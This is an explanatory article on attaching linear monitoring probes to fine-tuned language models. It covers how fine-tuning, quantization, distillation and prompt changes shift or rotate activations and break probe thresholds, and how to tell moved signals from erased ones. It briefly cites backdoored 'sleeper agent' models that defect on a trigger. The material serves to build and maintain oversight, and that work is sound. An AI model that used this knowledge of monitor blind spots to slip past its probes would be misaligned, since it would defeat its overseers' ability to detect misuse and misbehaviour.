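# Adding a monitoring probe to a fine-tuned language model while keeping its required behaviour

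## What a monitoring probe reads, and what adding one must preserve

A monitoring probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal state while the model runs and returns a score for one property, such as whether a user's request is harmful or whether the model's answer is dishonest. AI companies use these probes to screen traffic for misuse and for misbehaviour by the models themselves. Each probe is specific to one model because it depends on how that model encodes information. But models keep changing after release, mostly through fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a narrower set of examples. Anyone adding a probe to a model they have fine-tuned needs the probe to detect the property and the model to keep doing what it was fine-tuned to do.

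### From activations to a score

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token. In Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, each activation has 3,584 entries. Nobody assigns meanings to these entries in advance, but many properties correspond roughly to directions in the space of activations. For example, activations from harmful requests sit further along one such direction than activations from harmless ones.

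A linear probe looks for such a direction. It holds one weight per entry of the activation $h$, collected in a vector $w$, plus an offset $b$, and computes

$$s = w \cdot h + b.$$

To fit the probe, a developer collects texts with labels ($y = 1$ if the property is present, $y = 0$ if not), runs them through the model, saves the activations at a chosen layer and applies logistic regression. The regression maps the score $s$ to a number between 0 and 1 with the function $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. It adjusts $w$ and $b$ to minimise the average of $-[\,y \log \sigma(s) + (1-y)\log(1-\sigma(s))\,]$, a loss that grows as the probe assigns more probability to the wrong label. Fitting the probe does not change the model's own weights. In use, the developer flags any text whose score is above a threshold.

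The remaining choice is which tokens the probe reads. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) fit one of their two probe types on the last token of the prompt, when the model has processed the whole prompt. Averaging over all tokens is also simple, but it fails badly on long inputs. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested a linear probe that averages this way on requests for help with cyberattacks. It missed 14% of the short requests and 99% of those inside very long prompts, where averaging dilutes the few harmful tokens. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) score every token as the model writes and average the scores over a sliding window, so that a single odd token cannot raise an alarm.

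Probes are attractive mainly because they need little extra computation. The model has to compute its activations anyway, so a probe adds little more than a multiplication, whereas a separate classifier model has to process the whole text again. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, estimate that guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku costs roughly a quarter as much as running Sonnet. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system in which a probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. The whole system adds about 1% to computation. Google has deployed probes in Gemini, and OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as "Layer 0" of the company's internal monitoring.

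A second common reason for using probes is that activations reveal things the text does not, but the evidence for this is thinner. *Activation Monitoring*, an early comparison, found that probes and text classifiers make uncorrelated errors, which is a good reason to run both. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) ran a sharper test in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* They trained monitors to predict whether a model had changed its answer because of a user's hint or an instruction planted in a tool's output. Some monitors used activations from the original run, and others used activations from the same model rereading a paraphrased or reformatted copy. Monitors using the original run consistently scored higher, but by at most 0.014 over the best alternative, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. The advantage was larger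 on examples where a paraphrase would have changed the model's answer. Some information therefore seems to be available only in the original computation, but for most monitoring jobs, the stronger reason to use probes is that they need little compute.

### What fine-tuning changes

Full fine-tuning updates all of a model's weights. A cheaper and very common method, LoRA, leaves them fixed and trains a small add-on called an adapter. Where the model multiplies an activation by a weight matrix $W$, the adapted model computes

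$$h' = \left(W + \frac{\alpha}{R}BA\right)h,$$

where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices whose shared inner dimension $R$, the rank, is small, and $\alpha$ is a scaling constant. For a square matrix of width 3,584, a rank-16 adapter adds about 115,000 numbers to the 12.8 million already there.

The adapter changes the model's activations even though the base weights stay fixed. It changes one layer's output, so every later layer works from changed input, and a probe further up receives vectors that differ from those it was fitted on. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) describes the usual practice, in which a developer fits a monitor once on the base model, then compresses or fine-tunes the model without updating the monitor. After fine-tuning, such a probe often loses accuracy.

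In other cases, no probe exists yet because a company customises an open model for its own work and only then wants monitoring. Wu and Wei point out that each new model, and each new kind of harm, requires a newly trained probe and new labels. The number of labels needed depends heavily on the model. They trained probes that read every layer to tell true statements from false ones. To get halfway from guessing to the best achievable error, the probe needed 8,200 labels on the smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5 billion parameters) and 240 on the largest (72 billion). Wu and Wei measured this on base models, so the figures are only a rough guide for fine-tuned ones.

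### Is the signal there?

Before choosing a method, a developer needs to know what, if anything, has gone wrong. In the easiest case the property is readable, meaning that a newly fitted linear probe recovers it on held-out examples, and the developer only needs to add the probe. Anthropic gave an example in 2024 with its "sleeper agents", models it had deliberately trained to behave well until a trigger appeared and then to act on a hidden harmful goal. Linear probes added afterwards predicted when these models would defect, with detection scores above 99%. The researchers had fitted the probes on generic pairs of contrasting statements, which carried no information about the trigger or the harmful behaviour.

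Drift is a different problem, in which the information is still readable but the original probe, fitted before fine-tuning, misreads it. Suppose fine-tuning adds the same vector $c$ to every activation. The old probe's score becomes $s + w \cdot c$, so every score shifts by the same amount. The ranking of examples is unchanged, but the threshold is now in the wrong place, and the probe may flag nearly everything or nearly nothing. If fine-tuning instead rotates the relevant direction until it is almost perpendicular to $w$, the old probe no longer ranks examples correctly either, even though a new probe would readily find the new direction. Both cases can be fixed without changing the model, either by refitting the probe with labels or by mapping the new activations back to the old ones so that the original probe works again.

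Neither fix helps against erasure, where even a refitted probe finds nothing at that layer. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) explains that realignment corrects how a probe reads the model's representation, but only training changes what the representation contains. After erasure, the developer has to look elsewhere in the model, attach monitoring weights that can do more than a linear probe, or train the model itself to keep the information available.

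*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes five levels of monitoring: reusing the original probe, refitting a linear one, fitting a nonlinear one, moving to a different layer, and using a different model. Information that can't be read at one level may still be readable at a later one. A failed probe therefore shows only that the information is not readable at that layer by that kind of probe, not that it has been erased.

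### Reading is safe, training is not

A linear probe computes a score from a copy of the model's activation. Nothing is fed back into the model, so it generates the same text as it would without the probe. Users may still notice the monitoring, because the surrounding system can block or escalate an exchange when the score is high. A developer can reduce the disruption from false alarms by raising the score threshold, without changing the model.

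Any method that trains the model gives up this guarantee. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues decided against teaching the main model to classify its own inputs because doing so could have side effects on performance, would make patching less flexible, and would complicate an already complex training process. Instead, they add a branch at a late layer and train only that branch, which shares most of the model's computation but feeds nothing back into it.

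Whether an adapter changes the model's output depends on when it is active. Oldfield and colleagues train one as a monitor but switch it on only after the conversation has ended, when a question about the model's behaviour follows, so the text the user saw came from the unaltered model. The same adapter would change that text if it were left on during generation. For required behaviour, whether the trained weights take part in producing the text matters more than how many there are.

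### Measuring the signal

A probe's quality is usually summarized by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it is useful for comparing probes, but a developer deciding whether to deploy one also needs its recall and false-alarm rate. Recall is the share of positive examples that the probe flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of negative examples that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both, so recall means little unless the false-alarm rate is stated with it, as in "recall at 1% false alarms".

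A probe's performance at low false-alarm rates matters because harmful exchanges are rare. If 100 of a million exchanges are harmful, a probe with 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate catches 90 of them but also flags about 10,000 innocent ones. Two probes with nearly the same AUROC can differ a great deal at low false-alarm rates. In Duan's measurements of a probe for high-stakes situations, the median loss of AUROC after a model update was only 0.014, but the median loss of recall at a 1% false-alarm rate was 12 percentage points. For the same reason, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues replace the ordinary AUROC with a version that covers only false-alarm rates between 0.1% and 10%, on a logarithmic scale.

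Where to set the threshold depends on what happens after the probe flags something. Kramár and colleagues, screening ordinary Gemini traffic in which real attacks are very rare, weighted a false alarm on everyday requests ten times as heavily as a missed attack. By contrast, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, OpenAI tunes its internal probes to catch as much as possible and accepts false alarms, since a second layer reviews whatever they flag. It also sends a random 5% of unflagged activity for review, which is one of the few ways to learn what a probe misses in real use.

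All these numbers must come from held-out data, preferably data that differs from the training set in the ways real use will. The probe that missed 99% of attacks in long prompts looked tolerable on short ones.

### Measuring behaviour

For a probe that only reads, the behaviour check is a formality. Once a method trains anything that feeds into the text, it becomes half of the result, and Fel and colleagues accordingly report detection alongside behavioural measures. Three kinds of test are useful: scores on the task the fine-tuning was for, refusals (both of requests the model should decline and of requests it should answer), and the divergence of the model's outputs from those of a reference model. The standard divergence is the KL divergence,

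$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,p_{\text{new}}) = \sum_t p_{\text{ref}}(t)\log\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(t)}{p_{\text{new}}(t)},$$

where $t$ runs over all possible next tokens. The developer averages it over many positions in many texts, and it is zero only where the two models give identical probabilities.

Anyone adding a probe after fine-tuning has to measure this divergence from the fine-tuned model as it stood just before the addition. A method that undid the fine-tuning would bring the model closer to its base, so it would score well against the base model while destroying the required behaviour. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training with reinforcement learning, recommends measuring divergence from the base model on neutral prompts every 25 to 50 training steps, to catch unnoticed drift in general behaviour. That makes sense during fine-tuning, but not when adding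 a probe afterwards. Neutral prompts are also not enough if the required behaviour appears only on special ones.

General benchmarks can also miss changes in behaviour. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, Libon and colleagues (2026) trained models to be less harmful and separately measured their utility as the mean of three benchmark scores, each relative to the starting model: MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school mathematics) and IFEval (following instructions). Harmfulness fell a long way in some runs and stayed high in others, but utility hardly changed in any of them, so the utility score alone could not have shown which models had become less harmful.

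Averaging hides losses even within the benchmarks. Libon and colleagues accepted checkpoints that kept at least 95% of the starting utility. That rule was reasonable for their purpose, but a model could pass it after losing 15% of its instruction-following score if the other two scores stayed level. The instruction-following score might be the only one that matters to a customer who fine-tuned a model to fill in forms in a fixed format.

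Their trained models also show that a model can score well on safety while lacking a specific behaviour. They rarely refuse. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, one of them gave a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas. The answer is harmless, and training did not remove a refusal behaviour, since the starting models did not refuse such requests either. But if the fine-tuned model had been required to decline clearly and point the user to help, the same answer would have been a failure, and it would not have shown up in the harmfulness score or the utility average. Only testing that behaviour directly, on the fine-tuned model before the probe is added and again afterwards, would reveal the failure.

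## How fine-tuning breaks a probe that was fitted earlier

Suppose a model's activations have only two entries, $h_1$ and $h_2$, and a probe computes $s = h_1 - 1$ and flags any text that scores above zero. Before fine-tuning, harmful text has activations $(2,0)$ and benign text has activations $(0,0)$. Harmful text therefore scores $+1$ and benign text $-1$, so the probe makes no mistakes.

Suppose fine-tuning shifts every activation by $(-1.5, 0)$. Harmful text moves to $(0.5, 0)$ and scores $-0.5$, while benign text moves to $(-1.5, 0)$ and scores $-2.5$. Harmful text still scores higher than benign text, so the AUROC stays at 1.0. But both scores are now below zero, so the probe misses every harmful case.

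A rotation damages the probe differently. If fine-tuning rotates all activations by 90 degrees around the origin, harmful text lands at $(0,2)$ and benign text stays at $(0,0)$. The original probe scores both $-1$, so it can't tell them apart and its AUROC falls to 0.5. A new probe computing $h_2 - 1$ would separate them perfectly.

Smaller rotations do less damage. The activations of real classes form overlapping clouds. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, works out the case where the two clouds are round and equally spread. If the direction between their centres turns by an angle $\theta$, the original probe keeps a fraction $\cos\theta$ of the separation a refitted probe would get. By that formula, a 30-degree rotation lowers an AUROC of 0.93 to about 0.90, and a 60-degree rotation to about 0.77.

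### Shifts in released models

Ordinary model releases produce the first kind of failure. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) fitted linear probes for harmful prompts and set each threshold so that the probe flagged 1% of benign prompts. They then replaced the model with a later version without changing the probe or threshold. They tested 16 public updates and repeated two of them on a second dataset, for a total of 18 tests.

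The worst case was the step from the base version of Mistral-7B to its instruction-tuned version, where the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12% while the AUROC fell by only 0.0058. At a middle layer, the probe went from flagging 5% of safe but alarming-sounding prompts to flagging 48%. Updating the instruction-tuned model from version 0.1 to version 0.2 had the opposite effect, lowering recall from 0.738 to 0.365, again with almost no change in AUROC. Across the 18 tests, the false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten and at least halved in one. The AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058, so a developer who rechecked only the AUROC would have approved every one of these probes.

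Shire and Kim also tested how much of the damage a uniform shift in the scores explains. In 63 measurements from nine of the updates, they tried to reproduce the new false-alarm rate from the old scores. When they moved the old scores by the change in their mean, the estimated rate was within a factor of 1.5 of the true rate in 73% of cases. Also stretching the scores to match the new spread raised that to 90%. So fine-tuning usually shifts the scores and often stretches them too. Training a model on a probe's own score can produce a similar failure. Libon and colleagues found that such training moved harmful activations across the fixed boundary while the two classes stayed separable.

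The subject of the fine-tuning data can greatly affect how much a probe's false-alarm rate rises. Shire and Kim trained LoRA adapters on Mistral-7B with different datasets but the same settings. After 25 training steps on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, the false-alarm rate at the worst layer was 1.6 times its target. After 25 steps on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, it was 21 times its target, though by 100 steps it had fallen to about 10 times.

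Both adapters moved the average benign activation almost at right angles to the probe's direction, and the probe can't detect movement at right angles. The safety adapter moved the average further, and a slightly larger share of that movement lay along the probe's direction. Measured in the activations' original standard deviations, the movement along the probe's direction was roughly 2 for the safety adapter and 0.04 for the general one. A probe can therefore fail when only about 4% of a large movement lies along its direction.

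### Duan's benchmark

In these releases the original probes still ranked prompts correctly. Duan's benchmark shows that on many other fine-tuned models, the original probes rank prompts less accurately. It uses two instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and linear probes for four properties. The first three are whether a prompt is harmful, whether it contains personal information, and whether it describes a high-stakes situation. The fourth probe, which Duan calls refusal-compliance, separates requests that a model should refuse from safe ones that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. Its examples come from XSTest, a public set of 450 such prompts.

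Each probe reads the last token of the prompt at one of six layers (4, 8, 12, 16, 20 or 24). Duan fitted every probe five times on different subsamples of the training data, then applied twelve updates to the models:

- five forms of quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits to make it cheaper to run
- three rank-16 LoRA adapters, trained for general instruction following, for safety and refusal, and for rewriting text to remove personal information
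- the same three adapters merged into the base weights
- one QLoRA adapter, trained on safety data on top of an already quantized model

A "cell" in the benchmark is one combination of model, property, update, layer and subsample. Duan completed 2,520 of the 2,880 planned cells. The other 360 required quantized versions of Gemma that nobody had published.

Duan set the criteria before the full run. A big drop is a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05. An operational failure is an AUROC below 0.70 after the update, regardless of the probe's AUROC before it. A cell counts only if the probe had an AUROC of at least 0.75 on the unmodified model, and every completed cell met that condition.

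Quantization did almost no harm. Depending on the format, 0.8% to 3.3% of cells had a big drop, and none of the 840 quantization cells failed operationally. After LoRA fine-tuning, 43% of cells had a big drop, and after QLoRA 54% did. In both groups, just under 14% of cells failed operationally. If Duan's cut-off for a big drop is moved to any value from 0.03 to 0.07, the share of cells with a big drop stays below 7% for quantization and above 35% for every kind of LoRA.

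Duan suggests that quantization methods leave a model's activations nearly unchanged because they try to reproduce its original outputs. Fine-tuning has no such constraint, so even a low-rank adapter can turn the relevant direction away from the probe. The benchmark measures where probes fail, so it can't confirm this explanation. However, probes refitted on the updated activations recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC, which supports the explanation by suggesting that the direction moved rather than disappeared.

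Some of the extra damage under QLoRA, compared with LoRA, may come from the fine-tuning data rather than the quantized base. The LoRA figure averages over three fine-tuning datasets, while the QLoRA figure comes from safety data alone. In a smaller set of tests, Duan found that safety training hurt the harmfulness probes most.

Merging an adapter makes no difference to the probe. Merging adds the product of the adapter's matrices to the base weights, which leaves the model's computation the same apart from rounding. The median difference in AUROC between matched merged and unmerged cells was zero, and the two versions failed in almost exactly the same cells. A company that merges an adapter before deployment has to recheck its probes just as if it had left the adapter separate.

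Moving the probe to another layer offers only limited protection. Duan found that LoRA did damage at most of the depths measured, while quantization was harmless at all of them. The QLoRA losses were worst around the middle layers, where developers often place probes.

### Which probes fail, and whether a developer can tell in advance

The property matters about as much as the update. The table gives Duan's results for each property across all twelve updates.

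| What the probe detects | Median AUROC before | Median change | Big drops | Operational failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57.1% | 28.4% |
| Harmful prompts | 0.946 | −0.024 | 35.9% | 4.3% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21.0% | 4.0% |
| Requests to refuse | 0.993 | −0.005 | 7.9% | 0% |

These rates include the quantization cells, so they understate how often fine-tuning causes a big drop. Duan's totals imply that only 16 of the 768 big drops came from quantization. Even if all 16 were in the privacy probes, fine-tuning would still have caused a big drop in at least 82% of their cells. For the refusal probes, fine-tuning caused a big drop in at most 12% of cells.

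The refusal probes kept working even with adapters trained on refusal. Retraining a behaviour therefore does not necessarily break the probe that monitors it, and a developer can't judge the risk from the topic of the training data alone. The privacy probes did badly, and Duan offers two explanations: the presence of a name or phone number may be a fine-grained feature that training displaces easily, and some of the adapters directly changed how the model handles such text. The first looks more likely, because in the smaller set of tests the privacy probes lost between 0.13 and 0.15 of AUROC after each of three fine-tunings, some of which had nothing to do with privacy. These probes also started closer to the 0.70 line, which inflates their count of operational failures but not their count of big drops.

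Because the damage follows patterns, Duan could partly predict it. The predictors used only information available before anyone tests the updated model, such as the property, the layer, the type of update, the probe's original accuracy and the distance between the two classes in activation space. Duan scored them by how well they ranked the cells from largest loss to smallest, using a rank correlation where 1 is a perfect ordering. When the type of update was absent from the training data, the correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.58 for the best lookup table of past averages. When the model was absent, it was 0.67 compared with 0.64, a gain too small to meet Duan's own standard. The benchmark included only two models, so the predictors had little data on how models differ.

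Most of that predictive power comes from a cell's labels (model, property, update and layer). The labels alone gave a correlation of 0.67, and adding all the measurements of the probe and its activations raised it only to 0.70. The predictions can still help a developer who has time to recheck only 30% of the probes. Rechecking them in the predicted order catches up to 38 percentage points more of the big drops than the alternatives Duan tried. Duan recommends using the predictor to decide what to test first and never as a substitute for testing.

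### Distillation and reinforcement learning

Duan's adapters are small, so heavier training might do more damage. Distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a stronger model's outputs, is a good test of this. DeepSeek fine-tuned several open base models on 800,000 examples prepared with its reasoning model R1. Tsatsos used XSTest to fit probes on four of those base models, then applied the probes unchanged to the distilled models and to the original developers' instruction-tuned versions.

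The direction from safe to unsafe prompts turned by 30 to 35 degrees under distillation and by 17 to 34 degrees under instruction tuning, but the probes lost little performance. On XSTest, their AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.010 on the distilled models and between −0.006 and +0.027 on the instruction-tuned ones. On OR-Bench, whose prompts were not used to fit the probes, the changes ranged from −0.015 to +0.053.

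The formula for round clouds predicts that the probes should have kept 82% to 86% of the available separation on the distilled models, but they kept 88% to 98%. This is probably because part of the rotation was in directions perpendicular to the probe's weights, where it can't affect the score. Tsatsos also built 38 comparison directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How". Most turned by similar amounts, so distillation seems to have rearranged the whole space, not just the harmfulness direction.

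The angle of rotation is therefore a poor predictor of failure. The four largest rotations in these tests came with almost no change in the probe's performance. Fel and colleagues report one training run on Mistral that rotated the relevant direction by about 50 degrees and preserved the original probe's AUROC. General measures of similarity between two models also predict failure poorly. Between Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, the measure that Shire and Kim used never fell below 0.993, where 1 means identical structure, yet the false-alarm rate tripled.

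If training rotates the whole activation space together, a probe that uses only the angles between activations should still work, because the rotation doesn't change those angles. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) describes each text by its angular distances to a few hundred reference texts run through the same model. Probes fitted on these distances held up better after model updates than ordinary probes did. They could still fail when moved to a different model, even when the property could be read from that model's activations, so a rotation of the whole space accounts for only part of the difference between models.

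In Tsatsos's results, too, the probes still ranked prompts well after distillation, but the old threshold became less reliable, so a distilled model may need a new one. At the default threshold, the probes on the original models wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of the OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but are benign. On the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38% to 68% of them.

The evidence conflicts for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful outputs. Tsatsos dropped checkpoints trained this way from the study because their activations had barely changed from the base model's, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 for each prompt. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) followed a different model, a version of Olmo-3-7B, through reinforcement learning on code and found clear damage.

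Their probe, which was unrelated to safety, had to read from the activations which task a prompt had assigned to a particular name. The prompt assigned a task to each of several names, added distracting text and then asked for one name's task. Over the course of training, the original probe's accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while that of a probe refitted at each checkpoint fell from 0.864 to 0.792. Refitting recovered only about half of the loss, far less than in Duan's tests. Ravulapalli and Chadha explicitly decline to conclude that the recovered half was drift and the rest was lost information. A second measurement with refitted probes, on the same training run, showed no clear trend. The experiment does show that the original probe fitted later checkpoints less and less well.

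Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in training stage. The first stage after pretraining is usually supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example conversations. Later stages adjust the model using preferences or rewards. In Shire and Kim's tests on OLMo-2 and Tulu-3, two openly documented model families, the later stages changed the false-alarm rate by at most about a fifth, while the supervised stage in OLMo-2 multiplied it by almost six. The prompt format also changed at that stage, so the changes to the weights may not explain the whole increase. Someone who fine-tunes a finished chat model on new examples is adding another round of supervised training, and so has more reason to expect a broken probe than someone moving between two late checkpoints of the same model.

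### Which token the probe reads

The position a probe reads from also affects how likely it is to keep working after fine-tuning. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared six base models with their post-trained versions on judging whether a German text was written by a person or an AI. The prompt gave the text, then asked the question. Laubrock fitted probes on one version of each model and applied them to the other, using either activations averaged over the text or the activation at the last position of the prompt, where the model forms its answer.

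Laubrock measured the loss in $d'$, the distance between the two classes divided by their spread. A $d'$ of 2 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.92, and a $d'$ of 1 to 0.76. Over the text, moving a probe between versions lowered $d'$ by at most 0.15 on average at any depth. At the last position, it lowered $d'$ by an average of between 0.7 and 1.9 in the upper third of the layers. Laubrock standardised each version's activations separately, which removes a common shift, so this loss comes from changes in direction.

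The good result over the text may hide small losses, because on two of the three sets of texts most probes separated the classes as well as the test could measure. The third set, of short chat messages, was harder, but the largest loss for any model there was still only 0.16. At the last position, even probes fitted and tested on the post-trained model were weaker than before in four of the six model families, on at least one set of texts, so post-training may have removed some of the signal there rather than moved it.

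This pattern makes sense if post-training mainly changes how a model turns its input into an answer. The pattern also helps to reconcile the other studies, which probe different positions. Duan's probes read the last token of a chat-formatted prompt, where probes degrade most. Shire and Kim average over the whole prompt, and Tsatsos averages over the last eight tokens of raw text with no chat formatting. In a small check on 12 cells, Duan found that probes on the model's response lost 0.082 of AUROC, against 0.030 for probes on the prompt.

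Token position can't explain all of the difference in results, because the studies differ in other ways. Duan and Shire and Kim both trained rank-16 LoRA adapters and tested probes for harmful prompts. Duan found many large drops in probe performance, while Shire and Kim found no drop on average across five probe fits. But Shire and Kim fitted each probe on 3,200 prompts, and Duan used at most about 600. Shire and Kim also chose the best layer for each model, whereas Duan's rates cover all six layers, including weaker ones. At layers other than the chosen one, Shire and Kim saw AUROC losses of up to 0.11 in their tests of released models. No study has varied these choices one at a time, so a developer can't assume that any study's failure rate applies to their own probe. A probe fitted on plenty of data, at a well-chosen layer and averaged over the user's text, is probably more likely to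 keep working than one that reads only the final token.

### A changed prompt can break a probe too

When an original probe fails on a fine-tuned model, the failure does not by itself show that training reorganised how the model represents the property. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues, 2026) reports a control in which a probe failed although the model's weights had not changed. Gemma 2 2B was adapted to a comment-moderation task only through its prompt, either by rewriting the instruction or by adding learned vectors. A probe fitted under the original prompt scored between 0.77 and 0.83 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. On the adapted versions, the same probe scored between 0.16 and 0.73. Refitting brought the scores back to between 0.74 and 0.80.

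Aleksandrov and colleagues also tried a prompt of matched length that contained only padding. The padding taught the model nothing and made it worse at the task, but it degraded the original probe in a similar way. The probe's degradation is therefore weak evidence on its own that the adaptation changed how the model represents the task. Padding also produced other signs that researchers might read as traces of learning. At an early layer, a single shift common to all examples accounted for 95% of the movement under padding and 96% to 98% under the real adaptations.

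Failed transfer therefore shows that the original probe no longer fits the activations it receives, but not why. Fine-tuned models often come with a new system prompt or chat template, which can also change the activations. Three of the updates that Shire and Kim tested changed the prompt format as well as the weights. After one of these updates, the probe flagged safe prompts about ten times as often as before, and Shire and Kim could not say how much of the increase came from the weights. A developer who still has the earlier model can test for this by running the original probe on that model with the new prompt format. If the probe fails there too, the fine-tuned weights are not the only cause and may not be a cause at all.

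## Telling a signal that has moved from one that is missing

When the original probe fails on a fine-tuned model, the developer needs to know, before choosing a repair, whether the information has drifted or been erased. Running Fel and colleagues' five monitoring levels in order helps tell these cases apart, because each level lets the developer change one more part of the original monitor.

| Test | What success shows | What failure leaves open |
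|---|---|---|
| 1. Reuse the original probe | The old direction still ranks examples correctly | Whether the information moved or disappeared |
| 2. Refit a linear probe | The information is readable at this layer | Whether it is there in another form, or the fitting data were poor |
| 3. Refit a nonlinear probe | The layer holds the information in a form that linear probes miss | Whether another layer holds it |
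| 4. Read another layer | The model holds the information somewhere | Whether a better probe or more data would find it |
| 5. Use another model | The text itself contains evidence of the property | Whether the labels are wrong |

The first test requires little beyond a labelled held-out set. Even if the AUROC is good, the threshold still needs checking, since Shire and Kim's probes kept ranking prompts well while their false-alarm rates multiplied. An AUROC far below 0.5 means the activations must still contain something closely tied to the labels, because a probe that scores 0.1 would score 0.9 with its sign reversed.

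If the original probe fails and a refitted linear one succeeds, the signal has moved. This is the most likely outcome after ordinary fine-tuning, judging by Duan's benchmark, where refitting recovered nearly all of the lost AUROC.

A refitted linear probe can fail even though the information is present. Suppose positive examples have activations $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, and negative examples have $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$. Both classes average to $(0,0)$, and no linear probe can separate them. But the product $h_1h_2$ is $1$ for every positive example and $-1$ for every negative one, so a nonlinear probe can.

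Fel and colleagues found a real case of this kind in DINOv2, an image model. The property was whether a bird appeared against land or water, and they removed it with LEACE, which makes the average activations of the two classes equal. At the ninth layer, the original probe fell to an AUROC of 0.44 and a refitted linear probe reached only 0.59, but a nonlinear probe scored above 0.98. Within two more layers, linear probes worked again. A developer who stopped after refitting the linear probe at the ninth layer would have wrongly concluded that the background information was gone. By contrast, when one training penalty was applied at the model's last layer, even a refitted nonlinear probe failed, which is much better evidence of erasure.

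A success at the third level needs a comparison, because a flexible probe can compute a property from information that the model never combined. The developer should check how much the nonlinear probe gains over the linear one on the model as it was before fine-tuning. In one of Fel and colleagues' language-model runs, the gain was 0.02 to 0.04 AUROC and was about as large on a control model, so this is weak evidence that the information had become nonlinear.

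At the fourth level, it matters which layer works. Early layers still hold much of the prompt's wording, so a probe there may read a copy of the input rather than anything the model has computed from it. A different model, at the fifth level, provides no evidence about what the monitored model computes. Fel and colleagues give the example of a model that screens résumés. A separate model can detect from the text that an applicant is a woman, but it can't show whether that affected the screening model's decision. The fifth test is still worth running, because if a strong separate model can't recover the labels from the text either, the labels may be wrong.

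### A signal that disappeared during pretraining

Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, describes models in which refitting, nonlinear probes and a search through every layer all failed to recover a signal about prediction errors. A language model's loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A probe on a middle layer can partly predict which tokens will have a high loss, but much of this information is redundant because the output already shows how confident the model is. For example, if the most likely token has a probability of only 0.2, the output alone shows that the prediction is uncertain.

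Carmichael's measure, called observability, removes this redundancy. A regression first predicts each token's loss from two controls: the probability of the likeliest token and the length of the activation vector. Tokens with a higher loss than predicted get the label 1 and the rest get 0, and Carmichael fits a linear probe to these labels. The test on held-out text uses ranks instead of raw values. Carmichael removes from the probe scores $s$ and the losses $\ell$ whatever the two controls explain, and correlates the remainders $r_s$ and $r_\ell$:

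$$\rho_{\text{partial}} = \mathrm{corr}(r_s, r_\ell).$$

On the smallest GPT-2 model, with 124 million parameters, the raw correlation between probe score and loss was 0.514. It fell to 0.289 with the two controls, and to 0.211 with a third control for how widely the model spreads its probability over different tokens. In a stricter test, Carmichael trained a small network to predict the loss from the final layer and added its predictions to the original two controls, which left a correlation of 0.140. Probes fitted to shuffled labels averaged 0.014 under the original two controls, so the probe does pick up a signal beyond confidence, but one much weaker than the raw correlation.

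Across 14 models, the two controls removed an average of 60.3% of the raw correlation (range 44% to 76%). This matters when comparing scores from before and after fine-tuning, because fine-tuning can change how confident a model is, and that change alone may raise or lower a raw probe score for errors.

The erasure result comes from Pythia, a family of open models of different sizes that share their training text and most of their training recipe. Two of the eight sizes, with 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters, have 24 layers and 16 attention heads (the units in a layer that pass information between tokens). Their observability at the end of training was 0.105 and 0.106, and a second 1.4-billion-parameter model, trained on a version of the text without duplicates, reached 0.100. The other six sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, finished between 0.21 and 0.38. Carmichael treats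 anything up to 0.15 as too weak to count, because random and poorly trained probes score in that range.

No layer of the two weak sizes came near 0.21. Nonlinear probes reached only 0.139 and 0.172 on test data. Nor was the architecture unable to represent the signal, as saved checkpoints from two models of equal width show:

| Training step | Pythia 1B (16 layers, 8 heads) | Pythia 1.4B (24 layers, 16 heads) |
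|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.315 | 0.297 |
| 1,000 | 0.303 | 0.314 |
| 4,000 | 0.226 | 0.254 |
| 16,000 | 0.134 | 0.123 |
| 32,000 | 0.252 | 0.113 |
| 64,000 | 0.257 | 0.214 |
| 128,000 | 0.206 | 0.125 |
| 143,000 (end) | 0.246 | 0.106 |

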